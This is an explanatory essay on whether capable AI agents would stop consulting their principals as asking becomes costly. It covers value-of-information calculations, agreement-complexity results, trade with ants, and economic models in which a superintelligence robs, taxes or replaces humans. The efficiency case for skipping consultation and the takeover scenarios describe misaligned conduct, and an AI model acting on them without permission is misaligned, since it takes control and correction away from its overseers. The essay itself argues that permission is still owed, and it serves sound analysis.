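# When communication costs make capable AI agents stop consulting the people they serve

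## What asking a person costs and when it pays

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, such as writing and testing code, booking travel or comparing suppliers. People's instructions nearly always leave something out, and when the agent reaches a gap, it can either guess or stop and ask.

Suppose a coding agent is building a daily sales report for a shop with customers in several countries, and nobody has told it which time zone defines a business day. It would finish in a minute if it knew, but the person who ordered the report is in a meeting and will reply in an hour. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows this question in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, next to another agent's question about whether a checkout can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both agents have paused,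 and the same person has to answer both questions.

A wrong time zone would put some sales on the wrong day, but the agent may well guess right. The better it gets at guessing, and the faster it gets at everything else, the harder it is to justify the hour spent asking. Taken far enough, this reasoning implies that a sufficiently capable agent should stop consulting the people it serves. The agent could reach that conclusion simply because asking is inefficient, without any hostility toward them. Whether the reasoning holds depends on whether the answer is useful enough to justify the time and effort of asking.

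The *agent* is the party that acts, here usually an AI system, and the *principal* is the person or group it acts for. *Consultation* means that the agent presents a question, plan or proposed action to the principal before acting, and that the answer can change or stop what the agent does, so a notice the principal can only read does not count. The *capability gap* is how much better the agent performs a task than the principal does.

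Andrew Yao introduced *communication complexity* in computer science in 1979. It is the least number of bits or messages that parties holding different information must exchange to compute or agree on something. It doesn't measure how hard either party has to think. Economists call communication *cheap talk* when messages take no effort or resources to send and bind nobody, and *costly talk* when communicating takes effort or resources from the sender, the receiver or both. The question about the time zone is costly talk, even though it is only one sentence long, because of the hour at which it would be asked.

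### The asking condition

The *value of asking* is how much hearing the answer before acting is expected to improve the outcome. The *cost of asking* is the total burden on both parties of explaining, reading, replying, waiting and being interrupted. The agent should ask when the value exceeds the cost.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats a clarifying question as a special case of the value-of-information problem, which it traces to papers by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn the problem into a procedure for language models. The agent lists what the principal might want, assigns a probability to each possibility, and finds the action with the highest expected payoff. Then it takes a candidate question, imagines each possible reply, revises its probabilities and finds the best action again. The value of the question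 is the average payoff over the imagined replies minus the payoff of acting now. The agent subtracts the cost of asking from this value, then asks the question with the highest net value, or acts at once if no question has a positive net value.

Suppose an agent guesses its principal's wish correctly with probability p. A wrong guess loses 100 points, while asking loses 5 points and always reveals the wish. Guessing therefore loses 100 × (1 − p) points on average, and the two options break even at p = 0.95. At p = 0.90, guessing loses 10 points on average, so the agent should ask. At p = 0.97, it loses only 3, so the agent does better to guess, even though it will be wrong three times in a hundred. The break-even point rises with the stakes. If a wrong guess loses 1,000 points, the agent should keep asking until p reaches 0.995.

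The 100 here should be the cost of a mistake after any repair. If the principal will notice the error and can fix it at a cost of 20, asking at p = 0.90 gains only 2. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that takes such corrections into account when answering ambiguous questions for a user played by a language model. When the user could correct a bad answer afterwards, the assistant asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting the corrections. The other methods they tested showed the opposite pattern.

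They also extend a classic result about the value of information in decisions. If the agent updates its beliefs correctly and has the same actions available before and after the answer, a free answer never makes it worse off on average. If it would take the same action whatever the reply, the answer has no value. Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to ask. With GPT-5.4-mini, two versions of the assistant that asked to reduce uncertainty needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the version that asked to improve the final answer. Both were about as accurate as that version, and one was slightly more accurate.

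### An adviser who is right less often

So far the principal's answer has always been right. Now suppose it is right with probability q. For simplicity, there are two options, equally likely to be correct at the start, and choosing wrongly is equally bad in either direction. The agent and the principal both accept these starting odds, so they have a *common prior*, meaning that they start from the same probabilities and update them on their separate information. Their errors are independent.

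The agent favours option A and is right with probability p. The principal says B. By Bayes' rule the probability that A is nevertheless correct is

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

This exceeds one half exactly when p(1 − q) > (1 − p)q, which simplifies to p > q. So an agent that is right more often than its principal should stick with A even if the principal says B. It would also stick with A if the principal said A, so asking can't change the action and has no benefit, even if it takes no time or effort.

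With p = 0.90 and q = 0.80, a disagreement lowers the agent's confidence in A from 90% to 69%, and an agreement raises it to 97%. The agent still chooses A in both cases, so it is right 90% of the time, as it would be without asking. When q is greater than p, the agent should adopt the principal's answer, and asking gains 100 × (q − p). If p is 0.90 and the communication cost is 5, asking is worthwhile only if the principal is right more than 95% of the time.

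Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give the general rule for any number of independent advisers and credit it to Nitzan and Paroush's *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Each adviser's vote has weight log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of being right, and the option with the larger total weight wins. With two advisers the more accurate one always decides, but with three the other two can outvote the most accurate. For example, two people who are each right 80% of the time together outweigh an agent that is right 90% of the time, and the weighted vote of all three is right 92.8% of the time. The improvement over the agent alone is worth 2.8, but it takes two answers at 5 each.

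That last figure assumes that people's errors are independent of the agent's. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human and language-model predictions on forecasting and social-science benchmarks and found that their errors tend to be correlated. Telling the model to look for factors that others may have missed reduced the overlap without reliably removing it. People who share the agent's blind spots therefore add less than that figure implies. For a single adviser who answers only A or B, the result can hold without independence, as long as each combination of right and wrong answers from the two parties is equally likely whichever option is correct. The share of cases in which only the agent is right then exceeds the share in which only the principal is right by p − q, so a disagreement still favours the agent.

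The assumption that both errors are equally bad matters more. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the principal wants a database table deleted. Deleting it wrongly means a loss of 1,000, and keeping it needlessly means a loss of 100. Without asking, the agent should keep the table, because the expected loss is 90 for keeping it and 100 for deleting it. Suppose it instead asks the principal, whose answers are right only 80% of the time. A "yes" raises the agent's confidence to 97%, enough to delete the table, and a "no" means the agent keeps it. Asking lowers the expected loss from 90 to 38, a reduction of 52, even though the principal is less accurate than the agent. The result about weaker advisers therefore applies when both errors are equally bad, but for many of the actions people worry about most, acting wrongly is much worse than needlessly holding back.

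### Why averages mislead

The p in these formulas applies to a single question. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time overall, with a 0.99 chance of being right on nine questions out of ten and a 0.59 chance on the tenth, and its principal has a 0.80 chance on every question. Asking on the tenth question gains 21 at a communication cost of 5, even though the averages, 0.95 against 0.80, suggest never asking. Asking only on such questions gains a net 1.6 per question over the whole run, while asking every time loses 2.9 per question.

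Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, make the same point using losses instead of probabilities. In one of their examples, there are two equally common kinds of case, and the algorithm's average loss is 0.50 while the human's is 0.75. The algorithm does far better on one kind (0.20 against 1.15) and worse on the other (0.80 against 0.35). A combination that leans toward the better party on each kind, without following it completely, has an average loss of 0.45, which is lower than either party's alone. If the algorithm is at least as good as the human on every kind of case, no such combination can beat it, because the combination's loss on each kind is never lower than the better party's.

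Real people and models sometimes meet the condition. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models to tell a study's real abstract from a version with altered results. The models were somewhat more accurate, but adding human judgments still improved every team of models, provided that confident answers got more weight. Without the confidence ratings, the mixed teams no longer had a reliable advantage. The researchers deliberately chose models and test items that kept the gap in accuracy modest, because people might have nothing to add to a vastly superior teammate.

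All this assumes that someone can tell which questions are hard. A natural test is the agent's own confidence, but Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show why it is not enough in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They consider parties whose probabilities are calibrated, so that about 70% of the cases to which a party assigns 70% turn out positive. Any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into a yes or a no will in some settings do worse than the least accurate party, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

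The agent's 0.59 doesn't measure how reliable the principal is on the same question. A principal who is right 80% of the time overall may be right only 50% of the time on the questions that confuse the agent, and then following the principal's answer does harm. To rule this out, the agent needs a record of how this principal does on this sort of question. The exception in the theorem is that a calibrated party that puts the probability at exactly 0 or 1 can safely overrule the other, so a principal who steps in only on obvious mistakes could still help.

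### How a growing gap ends consultation

A more capable agent can stop asking because the person's answer adds less. The formulas so far cover this case, in which p approaches or exceeds q on more and more questions.

Consultation can also stop because questions take longer to explain. An agent can ask about a time zone without any preamble, but if it has just read two hundred files and wants to ask whether to restructure a database, the principal may need an hour's briefing before they can say anything useful. The answer could be as valuable as ever, but the principal has to take in more to give it and reads no faster than before.

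Wang and colleagues model waiting for a person as a cost separate from the interruption and the time it takes to answer. In their model, the person is free in any given period with probability a, so a question waits 1/a periods on average, and each period of delay on an unfinished task costs w. A faster agent loses more work in each idle hour, so w grows with the agent's speed, while the person's availability stays the same. The loss is smaller if the agent has other work to do while it waits, and such an agent may do best to ask earlier, since the reply can arrive while it is busy.

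The table starts with the communication cost of 5 from the first example, split into 2 for explaining and 3 for waiting, and a perfect answer. It then changes one factor at a time.

| Case | Value of the answer | Explaining | Waiting | Net gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent guesses right 90% of the time | 10 | 2 | 3 | +5 |
| Agent guesses right 96% of the time | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Explanation takes four times as long | 10 | 8 | 3 | −1 |
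| Agent works three times as fast | 10 | 2 | 9 | −1 |

In each of the last three rows, the agent does better to stop asking, but the reasons differ. At 96% accuracy, it has little left to gain from asking. In the two rows below, it still gets one decision in ten wrong, and the principal could prevent every one of those errors. A shorter explanation or a quicker reply would make asking worthwhile again there. The same changes would also make asking worthwhile at 96%, but only until the agent improved a little further.

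Agents may also stop asking without any such calculation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort and let it decide when to ask. Above the low setting, it asked very little, and its accuracy improved only slightly and unevenly. It asked more and did better when their method made it weigh the value of each question. The model seems to have used the extra reasoning mostly to compose an answer and little of it to check whether it had understood the request. At least in that experiment, fewer questions did not mean that the user's answers were no longer useful.

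### Facts, wishes and permission

When a person answers an agent's question, the answer is sometimes a fact about the world, such as which time zone the shop's accountant used last year. The agent may be able to find this fact in old reports, and a more capable agent will find it more often. The result about the less accurate adviser applies fully here, because the person has no special access to the truth.

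Sometimes the agent doesn't know what the principal wants. Dong and colleagues give the example of a request to book a flight to London that omits the budget, departure time and tolerance for layovers. They argue that no amount of capability can fill such gaps without outside input. That is right, but the input can be the principal's past choices instead of an answer to a question. In one of their experiments, the agent sees five earlier flight choices and has to predict the next one. More capable agents will presumably get better at this sort of inference. The principal's advantage should last longer for wishes than for facts because q starts close to 1, but p can still rise toward q.

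When a patient can no longer make medical decisions, a relative often tries to choose as the patient would have. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* notes evidence that these surrogates are often wrong. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* cites a 1994 study of 50 patient-surrogate pairs, in which surrogates predicted the patient's preferences correctly 67% of the time on average. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, the average was 63%, ranging from 17% to 97% depending on the scenario.

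In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using statistics to estimate what a given patient would want. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, their predictor would use patterns from a survey of many people's circumstances, values and treatment preferences. Patients are not a perfect source either. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of them changed their preferences in unpredictable ways.

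In the 1994 study, surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient beforehand were markedly more accurate. The asking condition doesn't account for this effect. An answer about wishes improves later guesses as well as the decision at hand, so an agent that evaluates each question on its own will undervalue the early ones. Asking now is also one way for an agent to reach the point where it no longer needs to ask.

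Asking for permission matters even when the answer is predictable. A surgeon may be 99% sure that a patient who is awake and competent would agree to an operation, and still has to ask. The patient's "yes" may tell the surgeon almost nothing new, but it authorises the operation. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why a human should be involved at all, ethical and legal considerations aside, once following the AI's advice is enough to beat the unaided human. The need for permission is one of those considerations.

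*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German anaesthesiologists and internists, found that attitudes toward using AI to predict patients' preferences varied widely, and suggests that different ideas of autonomy may explain why. A more accurate prediction serves autonomy if autonomy means that decisions fit the patient's preferences. But if it means that patients inform themselves, weigh the options and decide, a prediction does nothing for it, however accurate, and the calculation with p and q is irrelevant.

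The efficiency argument therefore applies to questions about facts and wishes, but it does not show that an agent may act without permission. The principal may be owed a request for permission regardless of how useful the answer is. Each request still takes time, and *approval fatigue*, the decline in a reviewer's attention as routine requests pile up, can make approval meaningless. The off-switch game addresses the separate question of how much an agent gains or loses by *deference*, which means leaving the final decision to the principal, including the decision to stop the agent.

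Through *delegation*, a principal can also give the agent permission in advance to decide without asking, perhaps for a whole class of decisions. If the person who ordered the sales report has said "use your judgment on formatting and dates", the agent may pick the time zone and finish the report in a minute. Without such permission, the agent does not have the right to decide alone, even if it is 99% sure that the person would have agreed.

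## Ants: dealings that fail for want of a shared language

In the examples so far, asking was always possible, though it meant a drawback such as an hour's wait or a few points of lost value. People can't ask an ant colony anything at all. When someone suggests that a very powerful AI might trade with people instead of harming them, a common reply is that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) examines why they don't in *We don’t trade with ants*.

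Ants could do work that people want, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carrying glue into cracks, and driving other insects off crops. People can't take this work by force, because killing a colony gets them only its dirt and a few crumbs. Grace therefore thinks the usual explanation for why people don't trade with ants is mostly wrong. That explanation holds that ants have nothing people want, and that people could simply take it if they had.

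She estimates what the work would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises this to $5 because the ants would need a reason to give up foraging. She supposes a colony of meat ants strips a 1.5-kilogram carcass in three weeks, or about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll, so the colony could clean the floor for about $5 a day. Light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour in the United States.

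This is a chain of guesses, and it counts a floor as clean once the crumbs are gone. But the margin is wide. If a human cleaner needs one hour a day, the ants save the cafeteria $30 a day, so it could pay an interpreter $20 and still come out ahead. An interpreter who charged $40 would cost more than the ants save, however good they were at cleaning. Grace's explanation for why the trade doesn't happen is that no interpreter exists, so people can't tell ants what they want done or that they would pay for it.

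She concludes that the comparison with AI partly fails, because people and AI systems can talk to each other. She expects it to fail in the other direction too, because ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do eventually, though perhaps not as soon as they become very powerful.

### Is language really what is missing?

Even with a translator, ants might have no concept of a floor that needs cleaning by noon and no memory of having agreed to clean it. Grace concedes that such limits may be part of the barrier to trade, but she replies that useful deals require few concepts and little ability to keep commitments. For example, both sides would gain if people could tell the ants that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden.

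Matthew Barnett made a similar point about mosquitoes in a discussion of AI and trade on the forum LessWrong. People would happily give mosquitoes stored blood, from cattle or pigs if need be, in exchange for never being bitten again. The mosquitoes would get a steady supply of food, and people would be rid of several tropical diseases. Barnett argues that this trade fails because the two sides can't coordinate, since mosquitoes can neither receive the offer nor commit to it, and that the difference in power matters little.

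An opponent answered that people are close to being able to kill every mosquito and might prefer to do that. Barnett replied that people would choose the cheaper option, that eradication would be hard and would damage the environment, and that technical progress should make stored blood cheaper too. This reply overlooks that people pay for eradication once but for blood every year. If eradication costs 30 and blood costs 1 a year, then, ignoring interest, eradication is cheaper for anyone who plans more than 30 years ahead, and halving both prices doesn't change that. The example does refute the claim Barnett was disputing, that a much stronger party always does best to wipe out the weaker one, but it doesn't show that bargaining would be the better option if mosquitoes could talk.

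Monkeys can trade with people using very little communication. A commenter on Grace's essay pointed to monkeys that exchange things with people, both in experiments and at a temple in Bali. Leca, Gunst and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours*, filmed the long-tailed macaques at that temple, Uluwatu, over 273 observation days. The monkeys snatch glasses, hats and phones from visitors and return them when the temple staff offer food. A monkey can refuse an offer and wait for a better one. People tried to barter for 98.7% of the stolen electronic devices and wallets, but for only 8.4% of the empty containers. The offers that older monkeys accepted varied with the value of the object they held.

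So a few gestures can convey an offer, a refusal and something like a price. But both goods are visible and change hands on the spot, so neither side has to describe anything or trust a promise. Hiring ants to clean a floor every evening would require describing the work and trusting a promise. The monkeys are also collecting a ransom, and the visitors would be better off if no monkey had learned to do it.

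The essayist Gwern raised a different objection to Grace: people can communicate with many animals, some of which understand payment, but still don't trade with them. A dog that stars in films gets biscuits, while its trainer collects the fee. People bred wolves into animals that want to please, rather than bargaining with them. Another commenter on Grace's essay pointed out that slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved and did not trade with them.

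These cases show that a shared language is not enough for trade when one side controls the other's alternatives. They don't show that language is unimportant, since most dog owners would gladly give a dog treats to stop eating things that make it ill, but have no way to propose the deal. Gwern's objection is still more worrying for AI, because a system that can shape what people want, as breeders shaped dogs, has less need to find out what they want now or to offer them anything in return.

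### How a cost per exchange cancels the gain

Rob Bensinger, also replying to Grace, argued that being useful would not protect people for long. In his view, human bodies are the best possible equipment for very few goals, so an AI that kept people only for their work would eventually phase them out. The usual answer is comparative advantage, which David Ricardo first formalised in 1817, according to Econlib's *ai and comparative advantage*.

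*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates comparative advantage with a person who needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, and an AI that needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person swaps a video for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Both gain, although the AI is better at both tasks, because the AI needs four times as much energy for a video as for a hamburger, while the person needs the same energy for either.

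The AI gains 10 joules from this swap. If ordering the video, waiting for it and checking it takes more energy than that, the AI does better to make the video itself. The person still has the same comparative advantage, but the trade no longer happens. Changing the terms helps only a little, because even at one hamburger per video, where the person gains nothing, the AI saves just 15 joules.

Now suppose that dealing with the person uses 3 joules of the AI's energy, leaving a net gain of 7 joules per swap, and that the AI then becomes ten times as efficient at both tasks. A video still takes it as much energy as four hamburgers, but the swap now saves it only 1 joule. The person reads and works no faster than before, so dealing with them still takes 3 joules, and the AI loses 2 joules on every swap. Ordering ten videos at once would bring the net gain back to 7 joules, since the two sides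 would talk only once.

The blog Second Thoughts lists "transactional overhead" among the holes in the economist Noah Smith's argument that comparative advantage will keep people in work. A reader countered that the AIs would be busy with fusion and curing diseases, so taking them off that work would be astronomically expensive, and people would remain the cheaper choice for everything else. That argument works only if someone cheaper than the AI can handle the dealings with people. If the AI does the explaining and checking itself, that also takes it away from fusion. Making its time a thousand times more valuable then multiplies both the saving and the overhead by a thousand, so an overhead that exceeded the saving before would still exceed it.

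The same problem arises between people. *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard* observes that handing work to graduate students, secretaries or people overseas is difficult because of the overhead and because they lack context, and that capable AI tools can go unused for the same reasons.

Even when the exchange benefits both sides, comparative advantage determines only who should do which task. As *on comparative advantage and agi* points out, it does not determine wages, which could fall below what a person needs to live on. The theory also assumes that each side keeps its own resources. The original AI could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person spends on one, so if it can take the energy, it has little reason to buy the video.

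### When the stronger party could simply take

In one model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), taking things uses up no resources, and an AI that is stronger than everyone else and always wants more ends up with everything. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026, first posted in November 2025) reaches a less bleak result. The AI in its model gives no weight to human welfare and wants people's zinc to make paperclips.

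If people can credibly punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals to whom people could flee, it takes only part of the zinc so that they stay. If there is nowhere to flee, it can still do better by taxing people than by robbing them, because people who have lost everything produce less afterwards. Let S be what it gets from robbing them in the first year, s what it gets in each later year, and T the yearly tax. The AI values next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's. Then it prefers to tax when

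δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S = 100, s = 10 and T = 40, a superintelligence prefers to tax if δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects it to be patient enough, since it has no natural lifespan.

In the last version, the AI has only one chance to deal with people. People produce just enough zinc for themselves, so the AI can steal almost nothing, and a sufficiently patient AI pays them in advance for more zinc. The worst outcome can happen only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI cares little about the future.

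The result depends on people's output being worth more to the AI than any other use of their land and energy. Thompson defends this assumption by arguing from comparative advantage that the AI's own computing power has better uses than making zinc. But suppose the AI could spend 100 once to replace people with machines that yield 60 a year, while taxing people yields 40. The extra 20 a year would recover the 100 in five years, so a patient AI would replace them, even though patience protects people from robbery in this model.

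The model also includes no cost of communication, though its versions would need different amounts of communication. Payment in advance requires an offer that people understand and a promise that the AI can rely on. Taxation requires hardly any conversation, and people in that version have no choices to make. A beekeeper similarly takes honey and makes sure the hive has enough food to produce more, without telling the bees anything. So a far more powerful AI can find it worthwhile to keep people productive and still never ask them anything.

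### Trading partners and principals

Ants are the limiting case of the asking condition. The cost of asking them is infinite, so no answer is valuable enough to justify it, whether the ants could save a cafeteria $30 a day or nothing. An observer who saw only that people never deal with ants could not tell whether ants had anything to offer, and might well conclude that they are useless. An observer could make the same mistake about a principal whose AI agent has stopped asking only because the cost of asking became too high. People and AI systems can talk to each other, so the cost between them is finite and somebody can try to lower it.

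The comparison leaves out that ants are not people's principals. People who run a cafeteria don't run it for the ants under the floor, so when they fail to consult the ants, they lose only some cheap cleaning. Someone whose job was to look after the colony would have to guess what was good for the ants from where they nest and what they eat, much as relatives guess for a patient who can no longer decide. Being unable to ask would then be a serious handicap, even if the ants knew little about anything else.

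Bensinger's argument about phasing people out is also weaker here. A machine can replace a person as a maker of zinc or cat videos, but it can't replace the principal as the person whose wishes the agent is supposed to carry out or whose permission it needs. This holds only for an agent that is trying to serve its principal, unlike the AI in Thompson's model, which is trying to get zinc.

Consultation also requires more understanding from the weaker party than trade does. Grace is probably right that two parties can strike a useful bargain with very few shared concepts, because each only has to recognise that the offer is better than nothing. But a principal who has to approve a database restructuring needs to understand what the change would do, and a message as simple as an offer of honey in the garden won't convey that.

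## How many messages a person and a machine need to agree

A person may not need to learn everything the agent has read to give a useful answer about a database restructuring. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved a theorem about two parties who start from a common prior and correctly update it on different evidence. If each knows the other's current estimate of an event's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, then the two estimates must be equal. This holds even if neither knows what evidence the other has seen.

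The result is less strange if each party treats the other's estimate as evidence. Suppose the chance that the restructuring succeeds is (2x + y)/3. Here x is 1 if the old records are consistent, which only the agent has checked, and y is 1 if no other department relies on the old layout, which only the person knows. Otherwise each is 0, and both parties start out thinking the two values are equally likely. In fact, x is 1 and y is 0. The agent doesn't know y, so it reports 83%. The person, who had estimated 33%, can work out that x is 1, because the agent would otherwise have reported 17%, and moves to 67%. When the person reports this number, the agent works out that y is 0 and moves to 67% too. They agree after exchanging two numbers, without either explaining what they knew about the files.

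### A limit that does not depend on knowledge

Aumann's theorem establishes how a conversation ends but not how long it takes. Aaronson worked out the length in *The Complexity of Agreement* in 2005. He began with the conjecture that honest people might keep disagreeing because agreement takes far too long to reach, but he proved that it does not. The formula in the restructuring example is his. He uses it to show that both sides have to speak, since the two estimates are still 17 points apart after the agent's message alone.

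His parties follow a procedure that the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis described in 1982. The agent states its estimate. The person updates on it and states a new estimate, the agent updates on that, and they repeat. Aaronson counts them as agreeing once their estimates lie within ε of each other, apart from a probability δ that they are still further apart. This takes at most

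1/(δε²)

messages. With ε = δ = 0.1, the two end up within ten percentage points of each other at least nine times in ten, and the limit is 1,000 messages. At ten seconds each, that is 2.8 hours.

The proof tracks the average of the squared estimate over all the situations that the prior allows. In the restructuring example, the agent's first estimate is equally likely to be 83% or 17%, so the average square is 0.361. Once the person has heard it, their own estimate is equally likely to be 0, 33%, 67% or 100%, and the average square is 0.389. The increase of 0.028 equals the average squared gap between the agent's estimate and the person's new one. Aaronson shows that every message raises the average square by this gap. As long as the parties are more than ε apart with probability at least δ, each message therefore raises the average square by more than δε². Since estimates lie between 0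 and 1, the average square can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

The limit doesn't depend on how much either party knows, which is unusual in communication complexity. Two parties who each hold n bits must exchange on the order of n bits to compute a typical function of them, even approximately. Aaronson's parties can exchange fewer because they only have to agree with each other and may fail with probability δ.

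In Aaronson's model, an agent that has read two million files needs no more messages to reach agreement with a person than one that has read two, because it never explains the files. The agent and the person only send each other numbers, and the limit stays at 1,000 messages. This counts against the efficiency argument for leaving people out, which holds in part that the agent's questions would take longer to explain as the capability gap grew.

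The messages in this version are exact real numbers, which could have infinitely many digits. Aaronson therefore gives a second version in which each party reports only whether its estimate is "high", "medium" or "low" relative to that of a bystander who has heard the whole conversation. The limit has the same form, but his proof multiplies it by 3,072, a factor he didn't try to reduce. For ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is about three million two-bit messages, compared with 1,000 for 1/(δε²) alone.

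It is also only an upper limit, and the restructuring example needed just two messages. Aaronson constructs cases in which exchanging estimates takes nearly 1/ε² messages, but a different procedure needs only one short message from each side. In that procedure, the parties deliberately garble each successive bit a little more. The best lower limit he could prove for all procedures is on the order of log(1/ε) bits, or about three bits at ε = 0.1. He left open where the true minimum lies between three bits and a thousand messages.

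The larger difficulty is how much the listener has to compute. In one of Aaronson's illustrations, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice puts it at 90%. Once she tells him her estimate, she should expect his next one to be 90% on average, rather than 10% or 15%. To respond this way, Bob has to work out which situations would have led Alice to name that number. This is easy with two unknown facts, but with n facts the prior covers 2ⁿ situations. Aaronson shows that parties with limited computing power can imitate the conversation by random sampling, in a number of steps that doesn't depend on n. But that number is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion when ε = δ = 0.1. The person avoids reading the files but has to do a calculation that Aaronson concedes is impractical.

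### Without a common prior

Aaronson found that the length of the conversation does not explain why people disagree despite the theorem, so he blamed the theorem's assumption that they share a prior. He observes that Sunday school lessons help set five-year-olds' priors rather than update a shared prior over possible religions. Training presumably helps set a language model's prior too, so there is no obvious reason why a model and its user should share one.

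Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, analysed what agreement takes without one. M is the number of tasks, meaning the things to agree about, such as how helpful an answer is or how well it protects private data. N is the number of parties, people and AI systems together. Each task has up to D states, one for every way the situation might be, and a function that gives each state a score between 0 and 1. The parties agree when, on every task, any two of them expect the same score to within ε, with a total failure probability of at most δ. Nayebi gives a procedure that gets there after

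O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²))

messages, where O(…) means at most some constant times the expression in brackets.

The term with D covers the messages needed to build a common prior. Each party starts with the states sorted into groups and can't tell apart the states within a group. Messages split these groups. A party can split D states at most D − 1 times, so N parties make fewer than ND splits in total. Each split may take on the order of N messages, which gives N²D messages for one task. The parties then have the conversation Aaronson described, extended to N parties. The high powers of M and N arise mostly because Nayebi divides the permitted failure probability among all the tasks and pairs of parties.

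For one task and two parties, the limit shrinks to O(D + 1/(ε²δ²)). With ε = δ = 0.1 and constants ignored, the second term is 10,000 messages, or 28 hours at ten seconds each. This is ten times Aaronson's limit because δ is now squared. But D soon becomes much larger as the number of facts grows. Twenty yes-or-no facts combine into about a million states, and a million messages take 121 days of nonstop talking. The D term takes 2.8 hours with ten facts and 340 years with thirty.

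If the two parties know all twenty facts between them, though, they don't need 121 days to agree. They can share the facts in twenty yes-or-no messages, and they then agree because the score depends only on the state. Nayebi's procedure may take 121 days at worst, but that doesn't show that another procedure would need as long.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), the retitled AAAI conference version, gives three lower limits that answer that question, in addition to the upper limit. In these limits, Ω(…) means at least some constant times the expression in parentheses, and ν measures how far apart the parties' priors are, with ν = 0 if they share one.

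| Limit | Kind | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits | Lower | Every protocol |
| Ω(MN²(ν + log(1/ε))) bits | Lower | "Smooth" protocols, which don't leave the parties' beliefs further apart than they began |
| Ω(MN²(Dν + log(1/ε))) bits | Lower | Protocols that first build a common prior by one particular method and in which no single bit changes beliefs by more than a fixed factor |
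| O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages | Upper | Nayebi's own procedure |

All three lower limits are for the worst case, meaning that for some priors and score functions, no protocol of the kind each limit covers can do better. Only the limit in the top row applies to every protocol, and it doesn't depend on D. With two parties and ε = 0.1, it is about 13 bits for one task and 13,000 for a thousand. The smooth version is nearly the same, because ν is at most 1 in Nayebi's result. Nayebi has therefore proved that having many things to agree about requires a lot of communication under any protocol, but he has proved that large tasks do so only for the narrower class of protocols in the third row.

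Nayebi concludes that people should settle on a small list of objectives for AI systems instead of trying to convey all human values, which follows even from the weakest of his lower bounds. More important for consultation, none of the four expressions contains a term for how much more one party knows than another. A wider knowledge gap could still lengthen the conversation indirectly, since people will probably give more capable agents more tasks at once, and larger tasks with more states.

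### Whose time the conversation takes

Counting messages treats a second of the person's time like a second of the machine's. Nayebi separates the two when he turns to parties with limited computing power. Such parties need two abilities: to evaluate the score of a given state, and to draw samples from what another party believes. Each has its own duration for humans and for AI systems. With q humans among the N parties, one round of these operations takes

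q(T_sample,H + T_eval,H) + (N − q)(T_sample,AI + T_eval,AI)

where H stands for a human. Take one person who needs ten seconds for each operation and one AI system that needs a hundredth of a second. The round lasts 20.02 seconds. If the AI system becomes a hundred times faster, the round still lasts 20 seconds. Nearly all the waiting was for the person to begin with, and further progress on the machine's side can't shorten it. Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person has to judge very little, is one attempt to reduce the human part.

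The total time is this figure multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with D. Nayebi calculates that the procedure could take a number of operations with about 19 trillion digits, even for two parties who share a prior, accept ε = δ = 1/2 and only have to imitate perfect Bayesian reasoners loosely. This is again an upper limit for one procedure, but he also shows that some of the difficulty is unavoidable for procedures that rely on this kind of sampling. If two parties' priors differ only about an extremely rare state, they have to draw a huge number of samples to encounter it. An agent and its principal may therefore agree on everything they are likely to discuss and still differ about a rare disaster.

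### A track record instead of a prior

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) relies on a record of past cases, since a doctor and a diagnostic model can't be expected to share a prior or do Bayesian calculations over millions of states. The model gives a prediction for a patient, the doctor replies with another, and they go back and forth until their predictions are within ε of each other. Then both see the true outcome, and they start on a new patient the next day. The doctor may have noticed how a patient reacts to touch, which is hard to enter into a computer, while the model has learned from far more patients than the doctor will ever see.

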